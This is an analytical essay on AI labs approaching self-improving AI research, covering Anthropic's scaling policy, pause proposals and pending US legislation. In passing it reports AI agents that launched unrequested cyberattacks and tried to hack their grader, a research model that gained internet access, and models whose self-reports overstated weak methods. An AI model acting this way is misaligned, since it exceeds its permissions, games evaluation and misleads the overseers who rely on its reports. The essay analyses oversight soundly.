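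Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an earlier date from the writer Benjamin Todd. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz also points out that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that, which is a reason to take the earlier dates more seriously than a year ago. But Todd's date assumes that AI's judgement will improve as steadily as its other abilities, and there is still little evidence for that. Erdil's 20% now looks too low, and Clark's 60% is defensible but probably a little high.

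Another objection is that the concept of self-improvement treats intelligence as a single quantity that a system can keep increasing, when someone has to define what counts as better. An AI that trained its successors to score well on benchmarks might produce models that were little better at anything else. This is a serious problem for predictions of an intelligence explosion, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The objection is less reassuring about safety, because one of Kaplan's fears was an unsupervised process that optimizes for the wrong measure.

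### Would there be a moment to decide?

Companies hand over work gradually, not through a single decision of the kind Kaplan described. Nobody at Anthropic had to pick a date for Claude to start writing most of the code. Researchers could similarly let AI choose minor experiments, then larger ones, and read its reasons less carefully each time. AI might already be training its successor, with human approval a formality, before anyone asked whether to allow it.

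Even if the work passes to AI gradually, some steps remain distinct. A large training run needs many expensive chips, which someone has to allocate, and someone has to give a new model access to the company's systems. A company can require a named person to approve each of these steps, and can decide in advance what that person must check independently. Without those checks, the approval could become a formality. In Epoch's test, a manager who read only the models' own reports could easily have approved two methods that did little or nothing.

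## Who is to make the decision, and what has been decided so far?

AI companies have made nearly all the decisions so far, mostly independently. In the Guardian interview, Kaplan appealed to governments and society to get involved, and he hoped to avoid a "Sputnik-like situation". The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 shocked the American public and pushed the US government into a hurried response. Kaplan wanted policymakers to follow AI closely enough that it wouldn't take them by surprise.

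### Who "humanity" is in practice

Kaplan spoke of a choice for humanity, but a few companies control the largest training runs. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Policy leaves most of the choice to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (Kaplan's post in 2025). They judge whether the company has assessed the risks properly and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on Anthropic's models adding little to the risk from other developers' models.

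The policy is also voluntary, and Anthropic can rewrite it. The same two people propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

The US government can put heavy pressure on an AI company. During a contract dispute, the Department of War declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before, according to Booth's *Behind my first TIME cover*. But the dispute was about the department's own dealings with Anthropic, and it gave nobody outside the company a say in how Claude's successors are trained.

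Kaplan also said these companies are under competitive pressure, because AI is improving exponentially and a company that fails to keep pace is soon far behind. Suppose two companies' models both double their time horizon every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026. If one company stops for six months, its rival's models will then have a time horizon about three times as long. That ratio will stay the same if both companies then progress at the same speed, and it will grow if the better models are also better at AI research.

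### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic scrapped its central commitment, which was never to train a system unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan (2026) recounts TIME's report of this in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Kaplan defended the change, telling TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens, and people valued the old pledge for a similar reason, since it was meant to bind Anthropic when it was tempted to keep training.

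Anthropic expanded on Kaplan's argument in the new policy, saying that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It argued that if a careful company pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it doesn't promise to do alone. In April Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, but this is a much weaker assurance than a promise to pause.

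Kaplan is right that one company can't stop the race by leaving it. But every other company can make the same argument, and then nobody stops, even if all of them would prefer to. His reasoning is therefore a good case for rules that bind everyone, but a weaker defence of dropping the pledge, because his claim that stopping "wouldn't help anyone" conflicts with Anthropic's own strategy. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, believes that when one company adopts a responsible practice, competition for staff and customers pushes the others to copy it. If that works for other safety measures, it might work to some extent for a pause, though a company that paused for long would lose its lead, which is much of the reason others would follow its example.

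In the June essay by Favaro and Clark, Anthropic set out the conditions under which it would expect to slow down or pause. Several well-resourced labs in different countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic said one lab could pause immediately, but thought this would mainly change which lab was ahead.

Checking whether labs had paused would be difficult, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and the chips have many other uses. A company that secretly carried on could take the lead. The labs would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The essay cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that countries can verify such agreements, but adds that building the means and the trust to do so took decades.

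### From a call to slow down to actual delays

By September Amodei wanted to act sooner. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out his two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The AI company Hugging Face was among those affected by the attacks. The damage was small, but he feared that in six to twelve months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

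He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one would behave. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably.

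OpenAI soon paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for a different reason, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Eleven days is too short to tell whether a company could sustain a long pause. But OpenAI stopped without a treaty, a law or a promise from its rivals, so competition doesn't rule out every pause by a single company.

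### What Anthropic's threshold triggers

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress in AI has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation.

For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of methods each used to triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

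Anthropic relied on the word "expect". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock market filing, which bases the decision on future models and the company's overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". An earlier version warned only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the assessment and the expectation can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading. METR's outside estimate of a doubling, published five days before the announcement, makes Anthropic's judgement easier to believe.

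Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy ties it to a set of precautions:

- ambitious research projects on protecting the models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- complete records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- systematic tests of Claude's alignment
- an internal team that is better at getting past Claude's safeguards than the outsiders Anthropic pays to try
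- public risk reports, which at least one outside expert reviews

Anthropic had already finished one of these, the work on its internal testing. It completed that work on 6 October using an automated system, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

The outside review could matter most, because the reviewers see the risk report almost unredacted, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their disagreements, though they can't block a model. The policy requires a review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic based its announcement on models it had yet to build, so it is unclear whether the announcement alone immediately required a review.

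Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a powerful state couldn't steal its models, that even its own chief executive couldn't get around the rules on misuse, and that its models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic commits to delaying its own development until it can make this case, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

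That condition will be hard to meet. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent leap to self-improvement, and quotes Amodei's view that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The policy therefore leaves Anthropic free to continue in a close race.

### Fourteen days

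Anthropic nevertheless chose to slow down a little. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next generation of models in January instead of November, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to detect misuse. Constantin reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers.

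One Anthropic measure applies directly to the decision Kaplan described. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving later models. Amodei called this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *AI* that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. In September he compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the driver needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the analogy so that the driver slows only to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that an AI improving itself would need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability.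 Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, far less than the year or two Amodei wanted in September. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly what Amodei wanted.

Even those figures overstate the delay, because the previous model can continue the research during each wait. The 14 days won't slow the process much, but they show that a company can separate training a model from letting it work on the next one, so someone has a definite point at which to refuse.

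In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which leaves the judgement with the company.

### What Congress could stop

Amodei wants a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a wider power to control the pace of frontier AI development. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, he wants the US government to be able to halt the development of advanced AI temporarily.

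By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating AI, but none had become law. As Transformer explains in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

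The SAFE AI Act matters most for the decision on letting AI train its successors. A company can spend months using an unreleased model to train its successor, so requiring approval before release could come too late. Evaluators inside the company could see how it was using the model, and a limit on the growth of capabilities could apply before anyone outside had access. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until mid-2028, well into the period when Kaplan expected the decision.

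Amodei had complained about this slowness in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Governments have taken some smaller steps more quickly. The White House has backed embedded evaluators across the industry and arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Do Anthropic's motives matter?

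David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of fearmongering to obtain regulation that would hold back its rivals. Nolan quotes him calling this a "regulatory capture agenda". Anthropic rejects the charge, and Amodei argues that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Others point to the timing of the June essay, which Anthropic published about a week after confidentially filing to go public and shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes a front-runner calling for a slowdown, and quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the call was genuine and thinks Amodei wants to go "full speed ahead". Anthropic didn't answer the magazine's questions. The November delays are some evidence against Giansiracusa's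 view, though they were short and, according to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the news.

Nolan also accuses Anthropic of inconsistency because it called for the option of a pause four months after dropping its own pledge. The company presented its decision to drop the pledge in February as a pragmatic response to competition and politics. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic will stop only when others do, but then its call for a pause does not require it to give anything up until they agree.

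These criticisms, like the charge that Kaplan's interview was hype, are about the speaker rather than the forecast. They are still a good reason to want outsiders to check Anthropic's figures.

Some of the same critics also dispute the forecast itself. Giansiracusa argued that having AI write more code shows only that it is helpful and doesn't amount to a great leap. That was a fair objection to the June figures, but METR has since estimated that the models themselves are improving about twice as fast. In his article on the Guardian interview, Landymore cited experts such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who doubt that large language models can ever develop into the powerful systems Kaplan fears. If so, Kaplan's forecast is wrong even if he is honest. The year's progress makes it less likely that these experts are right, but it doesn't settle whether such models can learn to choose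 good research.

Motive matters more in writing the rules. A general slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead, while a ban on using new models for research would most hurt the company with the best models. Legislators can work out such effects without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. Karpf agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company proposing the rules is ahead.
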